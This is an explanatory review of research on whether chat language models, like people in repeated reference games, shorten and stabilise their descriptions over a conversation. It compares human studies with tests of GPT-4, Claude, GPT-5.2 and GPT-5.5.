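# Whether current training can give language models the interactive adaptation of human conversation

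## How people settle on shorter expressions in conversation

Interactive adaptation is how people change their language during a conversation in response to what they have already said to each other. In its best-studied form, two people who keep talking about the same few things begin with long descriptions and end with short labels that both understand. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human writing, and researchers disagree about whether this training teaches them to do the same. Researchers test the models using a task and measures taken from experiments on people.

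Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, recorded one speaker describing the same abstract figure in six successive rounds. In the first round, the speaker said it "looks like a person who's ice skating", except with two arms sticking out in front. In the second, the speaker called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the listener to object. In the third, the speaker still mentioned the two arms but no longer used a questioning tone. From the fourth round to the sixth, the speaker called it "the ice skater".

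### The repeated reference game

The ice skater example comes from a repeated reference game. A speaker and a listener, whom many studies call the director and the matcher, have the same set of pictures in different orders. The speaker describes a target, the listener picks a picture, and the pair go through the whole set several times. Experimenters choose pictures that are hard to name, usually tangrams, which are silhouettes made from the seven simple shapes of an old Chinese puzzle. Because every picture comes back, experimenters can compare each description with the same speaker's previous description of that picture.

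Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1964 that people shorten their expressions when they refer to the same thing repeatedly. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) gives the example of a figure that speakers first call an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and eventually just "martini". Krauss and Weinheimer also showed that speakers shortened their phrases only if the listener could talk back, so practice alone does not explain the effect.

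Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran the task with eight pairs of Stanford students, who sat on either side of an opaque screen and put twelve tangrams in order six times. Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with most of the drop between the first two rounds. They also took fewer turns per figure, down from 3.7 to about one. The students misplaced only 2% of the figures.

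Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attributed these numbers to a process of acceptance. A speaker presents a description, and the pair treat it as settled once the listener accepts it, either by saying "okay" or by letting the talk move on. If the listener hesitates, they repair, expand or replace the description. The share of placements that took only one description and one acceptance rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the sixth.

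Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also used the order of the figures to test a rival explanation. Each figure that a pair puts in place leaves fewer to confuse with the next one, so a speaker needs less information towards the end of a round. In the first round, speakers used 4.6 fewer words with each step through the array. If only the number of remaining figures mattered, the fall should have been equally steep in the sixth round, but it was 0.4 words per step. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that the pairs were by then relying on descriptions they had already accepted. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because speakers averaged only eight words per figure in the sixth round, which left little room for a steep fall.

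Brennan and Clark (1996) called these settled descriptions conceptual pacts, meaning temporary agreements between two particular partners about how to think of an object. Because of these pacts, wording varies a great deal across conversations but little within any one of them, as Brennan (1996) summarises in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*. Brennan and Clark also found that speakers kept to an established expression with the same partner even after the surrounding objects had changed, which they would have no reason to do if they worked out the most economical description afresh each time.

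Eight pairs are too few to show in detail which words speakers drop and which they keep. Hawkins and colleagues recruited people online and analysed 83 pairs, who typed to each other in a chat box. Each of twelve tangrams was the target once in each of six blocks, for a total of 72 trials. After every trial, the speaker saw which figure the listener had clicked, and the listener saw the right answer. The speakers' descriptions became much shorter over the blocks, and the share of listeners who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last. About half of the listeners' messages contained a question mark, as in "is it standing?" Such questions are grounding acts, moves that build or check what the partners mutually take each other to know.

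Between the first block and the last, speakers' use of pronouns, conjunctions and determiners such as "the" each fell by more than 90%, and their use of nouns fell by 59%. Hawkins and colleagues turned each description into a tree of grammatical links and measured how far apart the dropped words were. The average distance was 2.77 links, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 for random deletions and 3.03 to 3.08 for deletions aimed at function words. The difference is small, but it suggests that speakers removed whole phrases rather than only the function words. Speakers were also more likely to keep a distinctive word, one they had used for only one tangram in the first block, than a word they had used for several.

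### The marks of a convention

People may also shorten their messages because they are bored or in a hurry. Researchers therefore look for several signs together before concluding that partners have formed an ad hoc convention, a short, stable expression that they come to share for an item during one interaction.

Speakers would be expected to shorten descriptions that have worked. Hawkins and colleagues found that descriptions of a tangram shrank more after the listener had chosen it correctly than after an error. The effect was specific to that tangram, since it was absent on the very next trial, when the feedback was fresh but the target was different. A general change in mood or attention would have affected that trial too. This analysis was exploratory and errors were fairly rare, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for shortening itself.

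Accuracy should hold steady or rise while the messages shrink. The Stanford students made so few mistakes that their accuracy could hardly improve. The online pairs got roughly a fifth of the first block wrong, and most were close to perfect by the last, although Hawkins and colleagues had removed eight pairs who appeared to be guessing or rushing. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 32 human pairs match pictures of twelve baskets over four rounds. The listener had four extra baskets, so nobody could get the last one by elimination. Each round, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points and the dialogue shrank by about 75 words.

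Stable wording is distinct from brevity, because a speaker can be brief and still use a new phrase every time. Hawkins and colleagues found that successive descriptions of the same tangram grew more alike as the game went on. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of words that a description repeats from the previous round and found no rise among their human pairs. These results are compatible because a pair can repeat the same share of words each round while using fewer words. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues interpret word overlap together with length.

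If pairs settle on labels by agreement, the labels should also differ from pair to pair. A label that every pair reached might just be the best one available. For one tangram, a handful of labels, including "ghost", "flying" and "angel", were each used by several pairs, while many other pairs had labels of their own. Different pairs' first descriptions overlapped a good deal, but their descriptions became steadily less alike. A speaker might begin with a person raising their arms like a choir singer and later keep only "choir singer", while another speaker who began with a similar description kept something else.

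When a new listener who missed the earlier rounds takes over, a stricter question arises: whether a label belongs to one partnership. Hawkins and colleagues cite Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) among the studies in which established labels did not carry over to a newcomer. Psycholinguists still disagree about how closely such labels are tied to a particular partner. Terminology also varies. Zeng and colleagues use "convention" for meanings shared by a whole language community and "pact" for what two people work out between themselves. Here, "ad hoc convention" means the expression a pair comes to share, and "conceptual pact" is used when discussing that expression's tie to a particular partner.

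### Why people adapt

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by proposing that partners try to keep their combined work low. A long first description can be worthwhile if it spares them several rounds of repair, whereas a speaker who minimized only their own effort would be terse from the start and leave the listener to ask questions. How much work the partners need to do depends on the purpose of the conversation. Zeng and colleagues contrast air traffic control, which requires perfect understanding, with small talk in a checkout line. Once the listener has accepted a description, it becomes part of the pair's common ground, the things they mutually take each other to know, and later references can rely on it. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in communication* that partners cannot keep common ground up to date without continually giving and seeking evidence of understanding.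 This fits the finding that speakers shorten their descriptions little when the listener cannot respond.

Another account, associated with Pickering and Garrod (2004), relies on a more automatic process, priming. Hearing or saying a word makes it easier to retrieve a moment later, so partners drift towards the same vocabulary without reasoning about each other. Priming explains repeated wording well but shortening less well, because it should make every word of the old description easier to say, including the words that speakers drop. It also doesn't explain why a wrong click by the listener should slow shortening specifically for the item being described.

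Other researchers stress what the speaker believes about the listener. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) describe a speaker who weighs how well a particular partner will recover the message from an utterance against the effort of saying it. The choice depends on the speaker's model of the partner, which covers who they are, how reliably words and meanings correspond for them, and how much they know. In a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark, people describing postcards of New York used bare place names when they thought their partner was a New Yorker and gave fuller descriptions when they did not. Beliefs even affect the reuse of words, which priming is meant to explain. Pearson and colleagues found in 2006 that people repeated a computer's words more often when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it presented an advanced one, although they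 saw the computer's words in both cases.

Uncertainty about the partner would also explain why first descriptions are so long. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A speaker may start with a favourite short name and surround it with detail until the listener has shown that the name works. Or the speaker may have no favourite, try one of many plausible descriptions, and keep whatever succeeds. Their data fit both possibilities and rule out only a strong preference that all speakers share. The data do count against a simpler explanation, that speakers keep talking until the listener interrupts, because speakers shortened their messages even in a chat box, where nobody can interrupt a half-typed message.

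These accounts overlap. In Wu and Cai's account, speakers weigh effort as well as knowledge, and priming may help any speaker remember the words that worked. But a machine would need something different to reproduce each process. A tendency to repeat recent words might be enough to imitate priming. Joint effort would lead a machine to be brief only if it faced some penalty for using more words, and reasoning about the partner would require it to keep track of what this listener has already understood.

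### Measuring shorter and more stable wording

The simplest measure is length, counted in words or in tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model's software divides text. Counting turns and scoring accuracy are equally straightforward, but changes in wording are harder to measure. Hawkins and colleagues represented each content word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, then averaged the lists over each description and compared the averages. This method treats "the car" and "the automobile" as nearly the same, although the change matters to a listener who has learned to expect "the car".

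In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) define word novelty distance as the number of words a speaker has inserted or substituted since last describing the same item. Dropped words are not counted, because people normally drop words as a convention forms. The count also excludes most function words, such as "the", but includes pronouns, numbers and prepositions. The word novelty rate is the distance divided by the length of the earlier message.

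Suppose a speaker begins with "red chair with curved wooden legs", which counts as six words, including "with". If the next message is "red chair", it adds no new words, so the distance and rate are both 0. If the next message is instead "small red seat", the speaker has added "small" and replaced "chair" with "seat", so the distance is 2 and the rate is 2/6, or about 0.33. Both messages are much shorter than the original, but only "red chair" is a step towards a stable label.

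Hua and Artzi reproduce a series of human messages that shows how the measure works on real conversation. The speaker starts with "dirty truck going towards the bridge" and then changes "towards" to "to", which gives a distance of 1 and a rate of 1/5. The third message adds a remark about how easy the game has become, which a mechanical count would score as many new words. Hawkins and colleagues removed such asides from their own transcripts by hand. The last three messages are all "dirty truck", and each has a distance of 0.

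Because the divisor is the length of the previous message, two new words give a rate of 0.33 after a six-word message but 0.17 after a twelve-word one. A speaker whose messages grow longer each round can therefore show a falling rate while adding just as many new words as before. With short messages, the rate can be high even when little changes: a single changed word after a two-word label gives 0.5. The rate is meaningful only alongside the distance and the message length.

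The overlap measure of Zeng and colleagues instead calculates the share of content words in the current description that also occurred in the previous one. "Red chair" scores 1 if both words occurred before, and "small red seat" scores one third if only "red" did. Measures of convergence, by contrast, compare an utterance with what the partner has just said, in words, syntax or style. A speaker can be perfectly consistent from round to round without adopting any of the listener's words.

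Any measure of shared wording needs a baseline, because two strangers who describe the same picture will use some of the same words by chance. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, built one from a collection of 42 human tangram dialogues. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair that described the same shape at a similar point in the game. Both speakers in such a pseudo-pair know the shape but have no history with each other. Real human partners shared more wording than pseudo-pairs did, and the gap widened as the game went on. The matching is imperfect. The pseudo-pairs averaged 15% more turns per round than the real ones, and the procedure left out nearly a third of the human rounds because the listener chose without typing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a diagnostic check, not as proof that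 shared history causes the overlap.

### How a chat model learns, and how the conversation reaches it

Developers train a chat model in stages. Each stage adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the text, where x_t is the token at position t. The text includes dialogue, so it contains examples of people adapting to each other. A pretrained model can continue a transcript, but it has no particular tendency to behave as an assistant.

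Instruction tuning supplies that tendency. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, using much the same objective as before. In the next stage, preference optimisation, people or another model judge which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and training makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a separate model trained to predict human preferences, which makes the method a form of preference optimisation. It can also come from a result that software can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. None of these methods inherently favours short, settled expressions, so any pressure towards them has to come from the text, the examples,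 the comparisons or the score.

A model's weights normally don't change during a conversation. The software passes the earlier turns to the model along with the newest message, and the model computes its reply from all of them. Hua and Artzi's prompt for a model speaker contains, in order, the rules of the game, the four pictures, a record of each earlier trial (the target, the model's message and the picture the listener chose), and the new target. Zeng and colleagues likewise gave GPT-5.2 the full history of what both partners had written.

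*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) formalizes the arrangement. The speaker is a probability distribution S(u | C, T, c) over utterances u, given the set of pictures C, the previous trials T and the current target c. The listener is a distribution L(l | C, T, u) over the pictures l it might choose, and a trial succeeds when l = c. T contains the partners' entire shared history. If the speaker's messages become shorter as T grows while the weights stay fixed, the model is adapting in context.

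Hua and Artzi saw good reason to expect language models to shorten their messages over a conversation, as people do. Models learn from human language, where this kind of adaptation is common, and the prompt contains the record of the conversation. Yet none of the five models they tested, including GPT-4 with vision and Claude 3 Opus, shortened its messages without being told to.

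## The view that current training does not produce this adaptation

In 2024, Hua and Artzi concluded from this failure that interactive adaptation "does not arise from current training regimes". Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after testing GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Later work has supported their claim that models keep using long descriptions, but cast doubt on their claim that pairs of models lose accuracy as the game goes on.

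### The argument from human text

The argument starts with a reason to expect pretraining to teach this adaptation. Hua and Artzi give the example of a patient who asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" and a week later just asks for "back meds". Human text is full of references that shrink like this, and a model in pretraining has to predict the later ones as well as the first. The first mention often appears earlier in the same document, so the model has the information it needs. If it puts most of its probability on the full description the second time, it gives "back meds" a low probability and its loss is high. Over enough such text, training should push the model towards expecting a shorter second mention made from the words of the first.

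*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons. Language models readily pick up patterns from their prompts, and a partner's naming habits are one such pattern. Preference optimisation should also favour shortening if the people who judge the replies prefer them brief and to the point.

Because the models did not shorten their messages without being asked, Hua and Artzi infer that training failed to teach them this habit, even though it appears in the training text. They write in their conference poster that the models "do not adequately model" the adaptation in that text.

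This last step is weaker than the others. A model might write long messages because it never learned how people shorten them. Or it might have learned this from transcripts but not apply it as an assistant, which usually has to explain things fully to a stranger. Training would be responsible in both cases, but in the second an instruction should be enough to produce the behaviour. Hua and Artzi's experiments help distinguish the two explanations because they varied the instruction.

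### Five models and four instructions

Hua and Artzi built their test on 54 games that pairs of people had played for an earlier study. Each game used four similar photographs, such as four arrangements of bananas and other fruit. Each photograph was the target once in each of six repetitions, for a total of 24 trials. In the new games, a model played the speaker and GPT-4 played the listener, because GPT-4 had identified pictures from human messages about as accurately as people do.

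The speakers were GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus and two openly released models, IDEFICS-80b-instruct and LLaVA-1.5-13b. Hua and Artzi had each model always produce its most likely next token, so random sampling could not change the wording. They also tuned the phrasing of each model's instructions on a separate set of pilot games.

The first instruction gave only the rules. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later repetitions than in earlier ones and kept introducing new words. Gemini's word novelty rate did fall, but only because its messages grew. IDEFICS and LLaVA tended to repeat their first message for each picture, and they did not correct it when the listener chose the wrong picture.

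The second instruction added the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, along with a request to consider how that amount might change as the game went on. GPT-4 and Claude now shortened their messages, though GPT-4 did so far less than people. Both still introduced new words at a much higher rate than people. The principle made no substantial difference without the request.

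The third told the model to make its messages shorter and shorter. GPT-4's and Gemini's messages shortened along a curve like the human one but stayed longer than people's throughout. Claude's messages started out the longest and ended as short as people's. IDEFICS and LLaVA kept repeating themselves. The three models that complied had a new problem because they kept changing their wording. For a photograph that a human speaker came to call "dirty truck", GPT-4 began with "construction bridge with a concrete mixer truck underneath", and its last three messages were "bridge construction", "overpass work" and "concrete mixer". Each is as short as a human label, but learning one does not help a listener understand the next.

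The fourth instruction dealt with this by telling the model to take its words from its previous message for the same picture and, once it could not shorten a message further, to keep using that message. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude then produced both signs of a convention, shorter messages and stable wording. Hua and Artzi do not count this as a success, because the instruction describes the expected result in detail and makes sense only in a repeated reference game, so it would be of little use in ordinary conversation.

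So in 2024 the three commercial models could shorten and stabilise their wording, but they did so only when asked. That fits the second explanation better than the first, at least for those models. The question stays open for IDEFICS and LLaVA, because no instruction changed what they did. The sample prompt that Hua and Artzi print limits each message to fewer than 20 words, which leaves less to cut than a free description would. Such a limit may have hidden some shortening, but it cannot explain why three of the models wrote more as the game went on. Hua, Wang and Artzi later found the same lack of spontaneous shortening in text-only games.

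### Why the messages might stay long

The most common explanation is that producing words takes a model no effort. Talking takes people time and effort, but Hua and Artzi write that models do not perceive either and so have "no inherent reason" to reduce them. People also forget long descriptions and remember labels. Jones and colleagues add that the transformer, the network design on which these models run, can look back at any earlier token in the prompt, so a model can potentially recall an old description without error, however long it is.

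This explanation is incomplete, because the effort of communicating shaped the text people wrote, and a good imitator of that text should show the same adaptation without bearing any effort itself. Hua and Artzi recognise this difficulty and call the failure surprising, given how much other human behaviour the models have learned from human data. The explanation also doesn't account for changes of wording that save no effort, such as GPT-4 replacing "bridge construction" with "overpass work".

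Zeng and colleagues suggest that imitation might fall short because training text captures the settled meanings that words have for everyone, while conceptual pacts come out of interaction between two people. A transcript may record that a speaker said "the ice skater" in the fourth round, but it usually leaves out the pressures that produced the phrase, such as the picture, the listener's hesitation and the wish to get the task over with. If this is right, the premise that adaptation is plentiful in human text needs qualifying, because a model may be unable to learn from much of that text when to shorten a description. They offer the idea as background and do not test it. A test would need models trained on texts with more and fewer of these exchanges.

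The third proposed cause is a bias towards repetition, for which there is direct evidence. Hua and Artzi noticed that IDEFICS and LLaVA kept repeating their first messages, and asked whether the models also rated repetition as more likely when they only had to score a text. For each of the 54 human games, they took the original transcript, in which the speaker's messages changed naturally, and made a second version in which they replaced every later message with the speaker's message from the first repetition. They then calculated the probability that each model assigned to each transcript, in total and averaged per token.

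Both models gave the repeated version the higher probability in all 54 games. If each choice were a coin toss, the chance of this would be less than one in a quadrillion. The repeated versions scored higher even though they were generally longer, and every extra token lowers a text's total probability. The models must therefore have given the repeated words probabilities close to 1.

Even so, the test does not show whether the bias came from pretraining, instruction tuning or both, because developers had already tuned IDEFICS-80b-instruct and LLaVA-1.5 to follow instructions. Hua and Artzi could not run the test on GPT-4, Gemini or Claude because the providers did not give access to the necessary probabilities. In the games, those three models changed their wording too much, so a bias towards repetition cannot be the general explanation.

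The comparison also favours repetition because there is only one way to repeat a message exactly and there are many ways to shorten it. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to an exact copy of "red chair with curved wooden legs" and an 80% chance to some shorter message, spread evenly over ten possibilities. Each shorter message then has an 8% chance, so the copy is more likely than whichever one the human speaker used, even though shortening is four times as likely as copying overall. Sampling many continuations and counting how often they were shorter would avoid the problem.

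An observation in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, because the researchers used a version of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, without instruction tuning. In games with tangrams, every speaker they tested repeated the same description at every mention of a shape when the software always chose the most likely token. This was also true of the speaker not yet trained to play efficiently. Descriptions varied only when the researchers sampled from among the likelier tokens, and even then that speaker did not show the human pattern of shorter messages and stable words. So a tendency to repeat can appear without instruction tuning, and part of it depends on how the software picks tokens. The model was not purely pretrained, however. The researchers had adjusted the part that processes images, using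 artificial games in which successive descriptions of a shape came from unrelated conversations. Those games gave no examples of shortening and might even have discouraged it.

### GPT-5.2 and the baskets

Hua and Artzi's speakers sent one message per trial to a listener that could only pick a picture. Human partners can ask questions, object and suggest names of their own, and a model might adapt better if its partner could do so too. Zeng and colleagues therefore let both partners write as much as they liked. Of their 89 pairs, 32 were two people, 18 were two instances of GPT-5.2, 17 had GPT-5.2 as speaker and a person as listener, and 22 had a person as speaker and GPT-5.2 as listener. Every pair matched the same twelve baskets over four rounds, and the speaker had to go through the baskets in a set order that changed each round. The people knew that their partner might be a human or an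 AI, but not which.

The table shows how much each measure changed per round. Description words are the content words the speaker used to describe the baskets, and overlap is the share of them repeated from the round before. A dagger marks a statistically significant change.

| Speaker and listener | Accuracy (points) | All words | Turns | Description words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | +4.0† | −74.9† | −4.1† | −36.6† | 0.0 |
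| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | −5.3† | +10.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and human | −15.3† | −24.7 | +0.2 | −37.3† | −0.1† |
| Human and GPT-5.2 | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7† | −32.0† | 0.0 |

Only the human pairs became more accurate while they talked less. They placed about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the last. Pairs of GPT-5.2 started higher, at 92%, but fell to 77%. The GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,350 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and about 1,380 in the fourth. In both rounds, around 450 of those words described the baskets, or about 37 per basket. Their overlap stayed at about 60%, but with descriptions that long, it mostly reflects a speaker repeating the same features.

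Much of the remaining talk was confirmation. Human listeners usually answered "got it" or "done", while GPT-5.2 as listener repeated the whole description and often asked another question about it, even when the pair had matched that basket without trouble in every earlier round.

When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and then fell sharply. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described one that was not the target. When one listener pointed out that the basket it was describing "was already placed", the model replied as if that settled the matter, which led to another mistake. Some listeners who had asked questions at first gave up. The model's descriptions got shorter, but almost entirely in the second round, and the overlap figures show that it introduced more new words as the game continued.

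When a person was the speaker and GPT-5.2 the listener, accuracy was the lowest of the four groups in the first round and never improved, and the pairs used the most words and turns. The speakers still shortened their descriptions almost as fast as they would have for another person. In one game, a speaker described a basket as a front-facing rabbit, and GPT-5.2 kept asking about its "little feet". The speaker adopted the word and by the fourth round wrote only "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2's reply mentioned the red eyes again, although the speaker had stopped including them. Afterwards, people rated the adaptability of human partners at about 4.7 out of 5 and that of GPT-5.2 at about 2.7.

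### Reasoning, prompts and memory

Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning set to "none", so it did not work through the problem at length before replying. They chose this setting because people in conversation expect quick answers. Critics could object that it weakened a strong model. The model still did some analysis, because the required format made it list the target's distinctive features and the baskets the listener might confuse with it before writing each message. This may have further hindered adaptation, since a speaker who lists distinctive features every time is likely to mention them every time.

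As a check, Zeng and colleagues ran more games between models, with at most two runs per condition. They raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to low, medium and high. They also removed most of the conversational advice from the prompt, and they paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5.

The pairs with the simpler prompt dropped from 100% accuracy to 75%, much as in the main study. With reasoning on, accuracy in the fourth round was 92% at low and medium effort and 100% at high effort, compared with 77% with reasoning off. Zeng and colleagues found no evidence of growing common ground here because accuracy did not rise steadily. But pairs that start at 92% or 100% have almost no room to improve, and their accuracy did not fall steadily as it did in the main study. One misplaced basket changes a game's score by 8 points, so these runs do not settle whether reasoning prevents the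 fall.

At high reasoning effort, a pair used 1,981 words in the first round and 1,809 in the last, more than pairs that did not reason. The number of words describing baskets fell by half at high effort, from 663 to 327, but rose by half at medium effort. With so few games, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The mixed pairs did badly. Accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50% whichever model was the speaker. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 33% to 63% in one role assignment, but fell from 25% to 8%, or one basket in twelve, when the roles were swapped. Pairs that misplace most of the baskets in the first round have hardly any successful descriptions to shorten, so these games are weak evidence about whether the models would adapt once they understood each other.

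A more serious objection concerns the information the models were given about the game. The instructions for each round stated that feedback from the previous round showed "DIFFERENT baskets". This was presumably meant to stop the model from describing an old arrangement, but the baskets were the same ones in a new order. A speaker who believes the objects are new has good reason to describe them in full. The setup also showed the pictures for the current round only, on the grounds that a human player could no longer see the earlier ones either. But a person remembers which basket "the scary rodent" was, while the model had the old words without the pictures that would link them to a particular basket.

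### Later tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

In June 2026, some of the same researchers followed up with *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They kept the baskets but added the pictures from every earlier round to the prompt, with the listener's right and wrong placements marked. They also told both partners that the same baskets would return and that they should reuse useful names. They ran 40 five-round games, each between two copies of either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, then the latest model. Half of the games used an implicit prompt, which asked the speaker to be concise but informative, as in the first study. The rest used an explicit prompt, which called for descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and for one or two words in later rounds.

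Accuracy was high in all four conditions. The drop in accuracy in the first study therefore seems to come from its setup, although the researchers changed several things at once and cannot tell which change mattered. Claims that models lose track of shared history as a conversation goes on should not rest on that drop.

The long descriptions did come back under the implicit prompt. GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and the counts fell only modestly over the five rounds. GPT-5.5 pairs used fewer words from the start, but they too kept giving full descriptions and confirming each basket. These pairs could see the earlier pictures, had been told that the baskets would return, and had a general instruction to be concise, so the objections about memory and misleading prompts do not apply to them.

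The explicit prompt cut the words per round by 63% for GPT-5.2 and by 76% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 speakers used about five words per basket in the first round and fewer than three in the fifth, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By then every word in a description had already occurred in the previous one, and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy in the last round was 92.5%. In the less accurate games, a label such as "dark round basket" could stay the same from round to round and still fit more than one basket.

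This repeats the pattern that Hua and Artzi found with GPT-4, Gemini and Claude two years earlier. The models can shorten their messages when told to, but they do not infer from the situation that they should. Zeng, Paige and colleagues likewise conclude that the models can produce the behaviour but fail to apply the general principle behind it. They are cautious about the cause because their two prompts also differed in reply format, required reasoning and interaction rules. A fair comparison would change only the sentences about length. Two copies of one model may also accept each other's labels more easily than two different partners would.

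These games leave one objection open, which is that models might adapt if they reasoned more. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this than the single runs with GPT-5.2. They tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in 45 pairs and compared them with the human pairs in their tangram dialogues. GPT-5's instructions closely followed those given to people and did not ask for brevity. Between the first and second mention of a shape, human speakers went from 29 words to 15, a 47% reduction, while GPT-5 went from 72 words to 69, a reduction of under 4%. At least for this model and this task, more reasoning did not produce the large early drop seen in people.

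The model pairs had less opportunity to adapt later on. The rules forbade players from typing the code that identified a shape on the screen, and the software ended a game as soon as a player did so, which happened in all 45 games. On average, a shape was the target 1.7 times per game for the models and 3.9 times for people. The stopping rule may also explain why, as Wang and colleagues report, GPT-5's success fell sharply in later rounds. There were 45 unsuccessful rounds in total, the same as the number of games. If the forbidden codes account for those failures, the failures come last because they ended the games.

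Wang and colleagues also used their pseudo-pairs, which combine speakers from different games, to test whether GPT-5 adapted its wording to its partner. Nearly 98% of turns in the real pairs contained an expression that both partners used, compared with just over 98% in the pseudo-pairs. They conclude that the shared wording comes from the model's general habits. However, GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and a turn that long will almost always contain something the partner has also written. A measure so close to its maximum could hardly have detected adaptation to a partner, so the turn lengths are stronger evidence for the view that current training does not produce it.

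Results on other tasks are similar. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Imai and colleagues in which leading commercial models played with copies of themselves and differed from people on at least three of four measures of grounding. However, Jones and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5 did become more accurate and more consistent in their wording, although their messages stayed almost as long as at the start.

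## The view that models form conventions, but not with people

Jones and colleagues found, as others had, that GPT-5 does not shorten its messages unless told to, but they did not conclude that it fails to adapt. In their games, two copies of GPT-5 misunderstood each other almost half the time at first and hardly ever by the end. A person and GPT-5 playing the same game also improved, but still failed about three times in ten at the end. Jones and colleagues argue that the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair rather than to either partner alone. On this view, a model may be able to form conventions with some partners but not others.

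### Compatible ways of seeing

A label such as "the ice skater" works only if the listener can see a skater in the figure. Jones and colleagues therefore propose that partners need a shared "interpretative stance", meaning that they perceive and sort the items similarly enough to build on each other's descriptions. Two people usually share such a stance. Two copies of a model may too, since they have the same architecture, training data and prompt, but a person and a model may not.

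On this account, conventions depend on dividing up the items in similar ways, so two copies of one model should do better than a mixed pair. On a rival account, conventions depend on keeping track of what a partner believes. People do this better than language models, so if the rival account is right, a pair that includes a person should do better than a pair of models.

Research on people supports the idea that a label conveys a way of seeing the thing it names. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) had 151 pairs of people describe 20 tangrams separately, play a reference game with ten different tangrams, and then describe the original 20 again. After the game, partners described the shapes they had never discussed in more similar terms than before. The more a shape looked like one from the game, the closer a player's description of it came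 to the words used in the game. If a label only named one picture, it would not have changed how people described the others. The change was small, and there was less evidence that it depended on discussing a similar shape repeatedly.

There is also some evidence that models describe tangrams with less variety than people do. People can see the same tangram as a crab, a sink or a spaceship. *SceneGram* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025) collected people's descriptions of tangrams placed in various scenes and found that the descriptions from multimodal models, which handle both images and text, lacked this variety. A model that tends to give the same few descriptions should agree more easily with a copy of itself than with a person who sees something else.

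### GPT-5 with people and with itself

Jones and colleagues gave each pair a grid of ten tangrams that looked like human figures. On each turn, the speaker saw which tangram was the target and typed a description of it, and the listener clicked on a tangram without replying. Both then saw the target and the listener's choice. The partners swapped roles after every turn for 50 turns, and each tangram was the target once in every block of ten. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and received the same instructions as the human players, plus directions for formatting its replies. The results cover 109 undergraduates, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

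The table gives the results for the first and last blocks. Overlap is the number of distinct words shared by two successive descriptions of a figure, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, and twice the human figure at the end |
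| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The GPT-5 pairs were more accurate than the mixed pairs and repeated more of their wording, as the shared-stance account predicts. Their accuracy rose quickly, to 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth.

That account is harder to reconcile with the first block, where the pairs of GPT-5 copies and the mixed pairs scored within two percentage points of each other. If the copies understood each other because they saw the figures in the same way, they should have done better from the start, when no pair had any history. Whatever the copies shared helped them only after they had begun to see the answers.

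The mixed pairs' accuracy rose by about 16 points, compared with 12 for the human pairs, who had less room to improve. The mixed pairs' descriptions also became shorter and more consistent, and all three changes were statistically significant. This suggests that these pairs formed some conventions, though more slowly and less reliably than two people do. Jones and colleagues' stronger claim, that the mixed pairs "consistently failed" to form conventions, fits the data less well.

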